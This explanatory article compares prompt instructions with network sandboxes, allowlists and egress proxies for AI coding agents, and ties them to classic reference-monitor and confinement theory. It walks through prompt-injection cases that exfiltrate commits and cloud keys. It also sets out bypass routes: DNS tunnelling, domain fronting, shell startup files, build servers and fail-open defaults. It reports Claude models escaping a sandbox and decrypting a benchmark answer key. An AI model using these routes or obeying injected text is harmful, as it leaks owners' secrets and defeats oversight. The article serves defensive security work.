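# Network sandboxing of AI agents and instructions in the prompt: what limits on reach can and cannot guarantee

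## What an agent can reach, and two ways to restrict it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that turn its output into commands, file changes and network requests. Software developers use agents to fix bugs, run tests and install libraries, often giving them the developer's own access to files and accounts. That access makes the agent useful but also determines how much harm a wrong command can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six government security agencies, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an organisation gives its agents and advises against ever granting them broad or unrestricted access.

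Anyone who runs an agent can keep it from taking an action in two ways. A prompt-level restriction is a limit stated in text that the model reads, and it works only if the model follows it. A reachability control is enforced outside the model and limits which machines and services the agent's processes can connect to. It prevents an unwanted action by blocking the connections that action needs.

### How a line of text becomes a network request

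A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a server. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does that work. It passes text to the model, runs the model's tool calls (requests to run some function) and applies rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

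A tool call is only text. To read a project's README file, the model outputs a short structured record containing the tool name `shell` and the command `cat README.md`. Nothing happens until the harness parses the record and starts a process. A network request begins the same way. If the command is `curl`, a standard program for exchanging data with a web address, the harness starts the program, which sends the operating system a request to connect to the named machine. The data leaves if a route exists and no rule blocks it.

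A limit can therefore act while the model generates the line, while the harness holds the line and has not yet run it, or when the running process tries to connect. The harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot monitor any process that the command then starts, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. For example, a build script that looks harmless can contain a `curl` command. The harness can also ask the user to approve each command. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one the more they saw.

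### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A coding agent at a software company, for example, works in a private repository, which holds the company's unpublished source code and the history of changes to it. The agent downloads libraries from a package registry, a public server that distributes them. It also connects to a code host, a service such as GitHub, which stores the repository and has a public tracker where outsiders report bugs. The file `~/.aws/credentials`, elsewhere on the same disk, contains a key to the company's account with a cloud provider. The company's one rule for the agent is not to send data outside the company.

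The agent doesn't need the cloud key to fix a bug, but it can probably read it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. Codex has a similar default. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on files outside the repository, so confining reads to the repository would break many ordinary tasks. The agent can therefore read both the key and the source code, and the remaining question is where it can send them.

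### The same restriction, made twice

The company can write its rule as an instruction in the prompt. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session, and a developer can put "do not send data outside the company" there. The harness places the instruction in the prompt with everything else the model reads, and it makes some outputs less likely as the model generates them. Anthropic tells developers that such instructions shape behaviour but are "not a hard enforcement layer". The model follows short, specific instructions more consistently, and when two instructions conflict it may follow either one. If the model outputs the forbidden `curl` command anyway, the instruction cannot stop it from running.

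The company can also enforce the rule at the network level. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts a program's files, processes and network connections whatever the program tries. It gives the sandbox an allowlist of the only destinations it may contact, which for this agent are the registry and the code host. When a process tries to connect, a separate program outside the sandbox checks the destination's name against the list. According to Anthropic, the boundary holds whatever command the model chose, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

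These two restrictions have the same purpose but do not prohibit exactly the same things, because the sentence is about data and the company, while the network rule is about the names of machines. An agent that pastes private source code into a public bug report violates the sentence, but the network rule allows the request because the code host is on the list. The rule also stops the agent from reading a documentation website, which the sentence does not prohibit. Someone has to turn the purpose into a list of destinations, and the list may match it only loosely. The preset list of common software sources in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the cloud version of Codex, has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. OpenAI also lets users restrict the types of request, so that an agent can fetch pages but cannot use `POST`, the usual method for submitting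 data.

Products differ in which restrictions they apply by default. On a developer's own machine, Codex's default sandbox mode blocks network access for commands until the user enables it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a developer who installs the program and writes a restriction in the prompt has that instruction and the approval requests, but no network rule. When the sandbox is on, it applies to shell commands, but its domain list does not limit the program's separate tool for fetching web pages. Bolin reports a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but leaves tools from other suppliers to enforce their own limits. An agent can reach whatever any of its tools can reach, so an allowlist on one tool covers only part of the agent's reach.

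The two restrictions also appear together. Codex adds to each prompt a message describing the sandbox's file permissions and network access, presumably so that the model doesn't try commands that will fail. The operating system enforces these limits with or without the message.

### Prompt injection

The sentence in `CLAUDE.md` is in the same prompt as text from other people. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a file, a web page or a tool's result, and direct when it arrives through the user.

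OpenAI's guide to internet access describes an indirect case that closely fits the laptop agent. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug reported on the code host. The report, written by an attacker, asks the reader to run a command that supposedly reproduces the bug and to give the output. The command sends the latest commit, the most recent recorded change to the code, to an outside address. The harness fetches the report and adds it to the prompt, the model outputs the command, and the harness runs it. If the sentence in the prompt is the only restriction, the outcome depends on whether the model gives more weight to the company's instruction or to the bug report. The allowlist would block the connection because the outside address is not on it.

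Bug reports are one of many ways an attacker's text can reach an agent. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, proposed code changes, commit history, responses from connected tools, and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. So if the agent works on a repository that someone else prepared, the file that contains the company's restriction can also contain an attacker's text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why no wording of the sentence in the prompt can guarantee that the agent obeys it. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this completely, because a database can treat everything typed into the form as data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a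 word, from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. Developers do train models to give priority to some parts of the prompt, and they mark outside material as data. David C thinks these measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but doubts that anyone will ever rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

In direct injection, the malicious instructions are in the user's own prompt, so the attacker needs no hostile file. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because this was a single prompt crafted by a skilled person, the count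 doesn't estimate how often such deception works in general, which controlled experiments measure better. The reason for the failure does generalise. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic judged that only the environment could have prevented the theft, through a network rule that blocks the upload and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of reach.

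Definitions of "direct" differ on this case. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack direct only when the attacker is the system's primary user, and indirect when the attacker is a third party. The security organisation OWASP, in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, counts any user input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, even when the user meant no harm. Anthropic calls the deceived employee's case direct because the text came in through the user. This is the useful distinction for defence, because a filter that scans web pages and tool results doesn't check what a trusted employee pastes in.

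### Three sources of harm

Attackers are only part of the problem. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm from agents:

- User misuse: a user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness.
- Model misbehaviour: the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for.
- Outside attackers: someone reaches the agent through its tools, files or network access, by prompt injection or by a conventional attack on the software around the model.

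Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The company does not expect better models to end this misbehaviour. Such models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to prohibit.

On the laptop, any of the three sources can lead to the same upload. A developer in a hurry might tell the agent to put a log file on a public file-sharing site, the model might send failing code to an online debugging service to fix a bug it is stuck on, or an attacker might plant the command in a bug report. The sentence in the prompt is probably most effective in the second case, where no other text in the prompt conflicts with it. In the first case it conflicts with a more recent request from the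 user, and in the third with text written to defeat it. The allowlist blocks all three connections because their destinations are not listed.

A conventional attack on the program that checks destinations could defeat the network rule. A user who controls the settings can also loosen it. Unless someone has locked the allowlist, Claude Code usually asks the user whether to allow an unlisted destination. How well the rule protects against careless or malicious users therefore depends largely on who can edit the allowlist.

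### The chance of a failure and the damage it can do

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It calls the second quantity the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If *p* is the chance that the agent issues a harmful command during a task and *D* is the resulting loss, the expected loss per task is *p* × *D*, and the blast radius is the largest value *D* can take.

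A prompt-level restriction acts on *p*. Better training and clearer instructions can make *p* small, but small chances add up over many tasks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disregarding the restriction on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one lapse over a thousand tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can also try to cause a lapse by repeatedly changing the wording of an attack. The restriction does not reduce the blast radius, because an agent that disregards it still has the same files, key and open network.

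The allowlist acts mainly on *D* when "failure" means that the model has issued a harmful command. Without the allowlist, the worst case for the laptop includes a stranger getting the company's source code and a working key to its cloud account. With it, the agent can still send data to the registry and the code host, and can still wreck the files it has permission to change, but its sandboxed commands cannot reach the rest of the internet. If "failure" instead means that the key reaches an unlisted server, the allowlist lowers the chance of failure, to nearly zero if it has no holes.

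Other limits also reduce the possible damage, some with less effort. Keeping a key out of the sandbox prevents it from leaking from there, whatever the cause, and giving an agent read-only access to a database prevents the agent from corrupting it. David C proposes a blunt estimate of the remaining risk, which is the worst outcome possible if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

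That estimate has been rising. A year before it published its account, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services; such access is now routine there. Anthropic advises containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. Containment also reduces the need for supervision. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that denied network access by default, approval requests fell by 84%, because commands inside the boundary could run without a person checking each one. People then check fewer of the agent's actions, so more depends on whether the boundary is sound.

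## How a network boundary is built and enforced

A network boundary for an agent has two parts. The operating system or a firewall blocks every direct route from the agent's commands to the network. An egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox, then provides the only way out. It checks the destination of each request and can refuse or alter the request. Claude Code's sandbox has both parts, and Anthropic's documentation is detailed enough to trace a single request through it.

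### One request, step by step

Suppose the laptop agent needs a library to test its bug fix and runs `npm install`, which downloads packages from the registry at `registry.npmjs.org`. On Linux the request goes through six steps:

1. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, a Linux tool that restricts what a process can access. The command gets its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces separate from the laptop's. Nothing in that set leads outside, so the command has no direct route to any server.
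2. Claude Code also sets environment variables, named values that a program can read when it starts. One of them, `HTTPS_PROXY`, contains the address of a proxy. `npm` reads it and sends its request there.
3. A small relay program carries the request to a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. The egress proxy listens at the other end, outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, describes this socket as the only way to the internet.
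4. The proxy compares the requested host name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
5. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its IP address, and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the laptop itself.
6. The proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions. `npm` and the registry encrypt that data with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, so the proxy forwards bytes it cannot read.

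The `curl` command from the malicious bug report reaches step 4, where the attacker's host matches nothing on the list. If the developer has set a strict allowlist, the proxy refuses the request and returns a 403, the standard HTTP code for a forbidden request. Otherwise the command waits for a decision. A user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" allows that host in future sessions too. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the hosts each command needs, and a second model, a classifier, reviews the list along with the command. Access to an unlisted host then depends on a model's judgement, so a company that wants a firm boundary needs the strict setting, which refuses such requests in every mode.

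On macOS, Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework, does the work of the network namespace. It blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

### Why a proxy setting is not enough

The variable in step 2 works only if a program reads and applies it, much as an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, an engineer at the software company V7, shows what enforcement requires by building a boundary in three attempts.

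The first attempt sets only the proxy variables. Most software uses them, but a few lines of Python that open a connection directly can send a secret to any server. The second attempt runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel, on an internal network with no route to the outside. This blocks the direct connection but leaves other gaps. Docker, the container software, still answers lookups of internet names. The agent can also reach every port that the proxy's container exposes, and may reach services on the host through the network's gateway address. IPv6 is another possible way out, because firewall rules written for IPv4 do not apply to it.

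The third attempt adds a firewall that allows connections only to the proxy's address and port. It drops everything else, including UDP, which carries most name lookups, and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`. A separate rule blocks traffic to the host, and simedw turns IPv6 off. The proxy variables stay in place so that ordinary programs find the proxy without further configuration. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, published a similar design in which the web server NGINX acts as the proxy and firewall rules drop all other outgoing traffic.

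The same difference appears in Claude Code. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, so inside the sandbox they cannot connect even to an allowed host. If the variables were the only control, those programs could connect to any host. Because of this strictness, a developer whose tests need a database may exempt the test command from the sandbox, which removes its file limits as well as its network limits.

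### What a rule can act on

A rule can only use the information available where it runs. A firewall handles packets and a proxy handles requests, but encryption hides most of a request from a proxy that doesn't decrypt it.

| Level | What the rule can use | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Numeric address and port | Different services at the same address |
| DNS name | The name a program looks up | What the program does after the lookup |
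| Host name in the connection | The name the client states when it connects | Anything inside the encrypted connection |
| Full request, decrypted | Method, path, headers and contents | Whether a permitted operation is harmful |

Rules based on IP addresses suit destinations whose addresses never change. Docker's sandbox tool blocks private network ranges and the machine itself by default, and also accepts rules based on host names. Public services are harder to control by address because their addresses change and many services can share one address.

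*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a policy for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The policy denies all outgoing traffic by default and then allows an agent three things: name lookups, an internal gateway that checks its tool calls, and the address of its model. The agent has no route even to the Kubernetes control server. Standard Kubernetes network policies match IP addresses, so to express this policy the operator needs rules that match names, such as those in the networking software Cilium.

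The three large cloud providers differ in whether their Kubernetes services can filter traffic by domain name. Google's includes such rules but caps each name at 50 IP addresses. Microsoft sells them as an add-on and warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs. Amazon's built-in policies cannot match domain names, so its customers must install Cilium or force traffic through an egress proxy. Narasimha reports no measurements, so the paper supports the logic of this design but does not show how often it stops real attacks.

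#### Names and lookups

DNS, the system that translates host names into IP addresses, can carry data out of the sandbox. An agent can put a fragment of a secret into a name, such as `fragment.attacker.example`, and ask for its address. The lookup eventually reaches the attacker's name server, even if a firewall blocks every web connection. Narasimha's sample policy permits lookups of any name, which leaves this channel open. simedw closes it by removing DNS from the sandbox and letting only the proxy resolve names.

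Resolving names at the proxy also lets it block allowed names that point to forbidden addresses. The usual target is `169.254.169.254`, an internal address where a cloud server can get temporary credentials. simedw's proxy rejects a name if any of its addresses is private or otherwise unreachable from the public internet. Otherwise it connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker cannot redirect the connection by changing the DNS answer after the check. Claude Code's looser check refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the credential address, but lets an allowed name connect to a company's private network, where developers often have legitimate servers. Versions before 2.1.284 had no such check and connected to any address an allowed name resolved to.

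#### Encrypted connections

When a program opens an HTTPS connection through a proxy, it sends the host name in plain text and encrypts the rest. By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks the connection based only on that name. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this through domain fronting, in which the program gives the proxy an allowed host name, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This works where one provider serves both sites from the same machines and doesn't check that the names match.

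The proxy has to decrypt a request to act on its contents. It presents its own certificate in place of the destination's, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. Programs accept this only if they trust the certificate authority that the proxy uses, and each programming language has its own way of storing trusted authorities. simedw sets five variables to cover them. If one is missing, some program fails with a certificate error. An agent may respond by turning certificate checks off, and can end up doing the same in the code it writes. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, so they reject the proxy's even if its authority is trusted.

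### Rules for operations, and keys kept outside the sandbox

A proxy that decrypts requests can restrict operations as well as destinations. In an NVIDIA example, a sandbox proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but blocks requests that create, change or delete anything. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows how to permit only `GET`, the method for fetching a page, in a few lines of code. Cloudflare's proxy can also change its rules during a run, so an agent can download libraries and then lose access to the package registry. A `GET`-only rule limits what an agent can alter more than what it can leak, because the agent can put data in the address it requests.

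Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine (VM) in the cloud and uses a proxy to apply rules specific to git, the program that records changes to code and sends them to the code host. When an agent pushes a change, the git client in the VM identifies itself with a credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy verifies the credential and checks that the push goes to the session's own branch, the separate line of changes the agent is working on. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, requests to GitHub's programming interface can reach only repositories attached to the session, and other requests are refused with a 403 error.

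These rules fit the company's purpose better than an allowlist entry for github.com. They would stop an agent from overwriting the main branch. They would also stop it from pasting private source code into a public bug tracker, unless someone had attached the tracker's repository to the session.

Adding the real token at the proxy, outside the VM, is called credential injection. Claude Code on a laptop offers a version of it for the cloud key in `~/.aws/credentials`. On Linux, sandboxed commands read a copy of the file that has a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved hosts. Requests to Amazon's cloud also carry a signature computed from their contents, so the proxy has to sign them again with the real key. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to the file.

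Developers have to set up all of this protection themselves, including naming each credential file, because Claude Code has no built-in list of them. Injection keeps a hijacked agent from stealing the key, but the agent can still use it by sending commands to the cloud account through the proxy. Unless the developer limits a key to particular hosts, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed domain. An agent that posted the placeholder to a public page on one of those domains might publish the real key, depending on which parts of a request the proxy rewrites.

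### Why network rules need file rules

Anthropic describes file isolation and network isolation as dependent on each other. An agent with open network access can upload any file it can read. If the network is closed but the agent has free access to files, it can still arrange for something outside the sandbox to make the connection.

On the laptop, the agent can do this by adding a one-line upload command to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the developer's shell runs whenever a terminal opens. When the developer opens a terminal the next morning, the shell runs the command with the developer's full access and sends the key. The agent's own process never connects to the network. InfoQ (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this kind of weakness a "trust handoff" flaw, and that several attacks on coding agents have used it without breaking the sandbox.

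Claude Code denies writes to certain files even inside the folder where the agent works, including shell startup files, editor settings, Claude Code's own settings, and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. No permission rule can lift this protection. A developer can turn off file isolation while keeping the network allowlist, but Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite its own restrictions for the next run.

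The network rules need the same protection, because they are usually in a file too. GitLab, a code host, met this problem with its own agents, which run on the open-source runtime behind Claude Code's sandbox. Language models tend to write scratch files to `/tmp`, which the sandbox mostly blocked. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* opened that folder and, in the same change, moved the sandbox's settings to a directory where the agent cannot write.

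File protection also has gaps. On Linux, the standalone runtime builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover repositories that the session creates later. If the agent downloads a second repository, it can write a git hook there, and the hook will run when the developer next uses git in that folder. Anthropic advises developers to review writable folders after unattended runs. A sandboxed command with access to Docker's control socket can also bypass file isolation by having Docker start a container with access to the whole machine.

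### What stays outside the boundary

Besides the tool that fetches web pages, several things run outside Claude Code's sandbox, with the developer's full access to the laptop:

- local MCP servers, programs that connect the agent to other tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol;
- hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session;
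- helper programs, such as the one that draws the status line;
- any command that the developer has exempted from the sandbox.

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files also work outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. A developer can put all of these inside one boundary by running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a VM or the standalone runtime.

When a sandboxed command fails, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. By default, the user must approve the retry. The retry runs without a prompt if permission checks are skipped or a rule pre-approves the command. A developer who pre-approved every `curl` command to avoid interruptions has therefore also allowed the upload in the malicious bug report to bypass the allowlist on a retry. One setting turns these retries off.

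Dangerous code can run before any boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file defines a hook. Claude Code used to read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook would run immediately. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings.

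Some traffic in cloud sessions also skips the allowlist. Claude Code on the web offers four levels of network access, from "None" to "Full", but the level doesn't govern the GitHub proxy. Connectors to other services also bypass it, because their traffic travels through Anthropic's servers. Even at "None", the session communicates with the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way. No agent with a remote model can avoid this, since everything in its prompt goes to the model's provider.

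### Sandboxes that fail open

When a control breaks, it fails closed if it blocks the action it was guarding and fails open if it lets the action through. A network boundary that fails open can leave an agent with unrestricted access while everyone involved believes the limits are in place.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents a default of this kind. GitLab runs its agents as automated jobs on build machines and wraps each job in the sandbox runtime. If a project uses a custom software image without the runtime, or the job lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, the job logs a warning and runs anyway. The administrator's network rules then don't apply, and the agent can reach any destination the build machine can.

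A newer setting makes jobs fail instead of running without the sandbox, but GitLab acknowledges that the check is limited. The job only looks for a command named `srt`, the runtime's short name. A project with its own image or setup script controls which program has that name, so it could supply one that isolates nothing. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting traffic outside the job, with a firewall on the build machine or a Kubernetes policy. GitLab also notes that the setup script runs outside the sandbox, with access tokens belonging to whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can therefore influence commands that run with a colleague's identity.

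Claude Code also fails open by default, running commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. Developers can set it to exit instead. The standalone runtime is stricter, starting with the network blocked if there is no settings file and not starting at all if the file is invalid. However, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in an early version of the runtime, which did not properly enforce network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. The strictest policy could therefore leave the network open. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

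Vendors have a commercial reason to let agents keep working when a sandbox fails. In June 2026, a change to GitLab's default agent configuration stopped many agents from starting, but only where the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the failure to the sandbox's egress proxy, which did not support WebSocket, a type of long-lived connection that the agents needed. If a vendor's sandbox fails closed, every fault of this sort becomes an outage, which probably explains why warnings are a common default.

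An operator can catch a silent sandbox failure by asking the agent itself to run a few commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home directory, as Anthropic suggests. Commands that the developer types usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it.

### Process sandboxes and virtual machines

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt restrict a process that shares the laptop's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel could let the process escape. A VM has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the guest system still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates VMs from the host. gVisor is between these designs. It gives a container a substitute kernel that handles most of its requests and exposes less of the real one.

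Anthropic uses all three. It runs code for the claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers on its own servers, Claude Code's commands in a process sandbox, and code for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, in a full VM. The choice depends as much on the user as on the threat. A developer can judge a request to act outside a sandbox, but many office workers cannot read shell commands, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't rely on their approval. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full administrative control inside the VM.

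Stronger isolation is harder to run. Cowork's first version kept the whole agent loop inside the VM, where no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions, but the product stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host, leaving only code execution inside the VM, so that Claude could still answer and help diagnose the fault. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the computer. On Kubernetes, the choice of isolation also depends on the provider. Narasimha finds that Google manages gVisor sandboxes for its customers and Microsoft manages lightweight VMs, while Amazon's customers must install and patch either one themselves.

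A VM also hides the agent's activity from the company's own security team. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches the processes and files on employees' computers for signs of intrusion. Cowork appears to that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. An egress proxy makes some of the agent's activity visible again, because every request passes through it. CNCF's design records each request in a standard format that existing security tools can read. Those records cover only network traffic, so they don't show an agent destroying files inside the VM.

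In Anthropic's experience, the kernel and hypervisor held, but the allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself let through an upload to an attacker's account at an approved destination. A new custom proxy hasn't been through the years of attacks and repairs that a widely used hypervisor has.

### Grading a sandbox

Since "sandboxed" can describe anything from an environment variable to a VM, some people have tried to grade the differences. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells software development environments, recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logging, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

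- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit depends on cooperation, as with proxy variables.
- 2: software enforces it, and the process cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces it, irreversibly once applied.
- 4: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when there is no network device or an outside proxy holds the key.

The scheme counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, because file and network isolation depend on each other. A product with an excellent firewall would fail this test if it let the agent rewrite its own settings.

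The published scores are less reliable than the scale. The project has graded 26 products, nearly all from their documentation, although it supplies a program for testing a real sandbox. A grade based on documentation would miss the bug that opened the network when the allowlist was empty. A single score for a layer can also hide a weakness in one part of it. Claude Code's Linux sandbox would earn a 3 or a 4 for its network namespace but perhaps only a 2 for its proxy, because a user can reconfigure it. All permitted traffic depends on that proxy. The strength score also measures only how hard a rule is to bypass, not how much the rule permits.

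## What security theory says a boundary can guarantee

A network boundary can guarantee that no request from an agent's processes reaches an unlisted server if four conditions hold: every route from those processes to the network runs through one component, that component checks every request, the agent cannot alter it, and it applies its rules correctly. The guarantee holds for any prompt and any command the model outputs, because none of the conditions concerns the model.

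The conditions date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, therefore assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program on the machine. An agent that has read an attacker's text is in much the same position as that user. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the model as the untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel, which has to check every request from the model.

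### The reference monitor

Anderson's proposal was a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it for every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A small monitor can be checked for correctness, though its size doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Anderson thought attack exercises were a poor substitute for that check. Testers can prove that a system has flaws by breaking in, but if they fail, its security is still unknown.

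Honeywell's HIS 635, a system of the time, shows how hard it is to meet the requirements together. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but suspended the check while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor would close that gap, but the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

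Current sandboxes have failed in each of these ways. Programs can bypass a monitor that relies on proxy variables, agents can tamper with an unprotected settings file, and the empty-allowlist bug in Anthropic's runtime was an error in the monitor itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar ideas into general design principles. One is that a boundary should list what it permits, not what it forbids. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. They also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system.

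That warning applies here because the boundary guarantees only that certain processes cannot connect to unlisted servers. It allows requests to listed servers by design, and what happens after that depends on the listed server.

### Transitive reach

An agent's transitive reach is what it can affect through the services it is allowed to contact, beyond those services themselves. To calculate it, draw a graph with a node for each machine or service. Draw an arrow from *u* to *v* if someone who can send requests to *u* can cause *u* to contact *v*. Then start with the allowlist and keep adding whatever the arrows lead to:

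- R₀ = the allowlist
- Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every node that has an arrow from a node in Rₖ

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one node, so on a finite graph it always ends.

Suppose the laptop agent's network has five nodes: the agent, the package registry, the code host, a build server and an outside server that belongs to an attacker. The allowlist contains the registry and the code host. The code host starts a job on the build server whenever someone pushes a change, and the job runs scripts from the repository. The build server has open internet access.

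| Round | Added | Reach so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | registry, code host | registry, code host |
| 1 | build server | registry, code host, build server |
| 2 | outside server | registry, code host, build server, outside server |
| 3 | nothing | unchanged |

Even if the proxy on the laptop works perfectly, the agent can still reach the attacker by adding an upload command to a build script and pushing the change. The build server then makes the connection. The company can block that connection by giving the build server its own allowlist. It can also require a person to approve each job before it starts, in which case whether a pushed change reaches the build server depends on that person's judgement.

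Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) states the rule that if a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, the second program must be confined too. A program is trusted if the owner of the data believes it will neither leak the data nor help its caller leak them. Every entry on an allowlist therefore needs either that trust or a boundary of its own. A company that lists a code host because its developers need it may never have considered whether the host would help an agent leak data.

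The danger is easy to miss because each connection looks harmless by itself. Anderson (1972) made this point about Air Force computers in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study, Volume 2*. Direct exchanges between the computers seemed safe, which hid the risks of linking them into networks.

The calculation can err in both directions. It overstates reach when an arrow exists but the agent cannot use it for anything harmful, as when the build server contacts an outside server only to download one fixed file. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, criticised this kind of analysis for producing many cases that cannot occur but that someone still has to examine. The calculation understates reach when an arrow is missing from the graph. This error is more serious for security and hard to rule out, because customers of a commercial service rarely know everything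 the service will contact on request. Some of the missing arrows come from confused deputies, which are services that use their own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's rule was part of a larger question: how can a customer run someone else's program on confidential data and make sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner? In the laptop case, the customer is the company, the program is whatever the agent runs, and the owner is the attacker who wrote the bug report. Wrong output is evidence that the program did its work badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

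Lampson listed ways for the program to leak and sorted the channels into three groups:

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. The simplest is a file in the owner's directory.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, since the program can encode data in the amount.
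- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy computing and reading from disk, and another program can detect the pattern in how fast the machine runs.

Even permission to read can create a storage channel. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program can open and close the file to send one bit at a time to an outside program that keeps trying to write to it.

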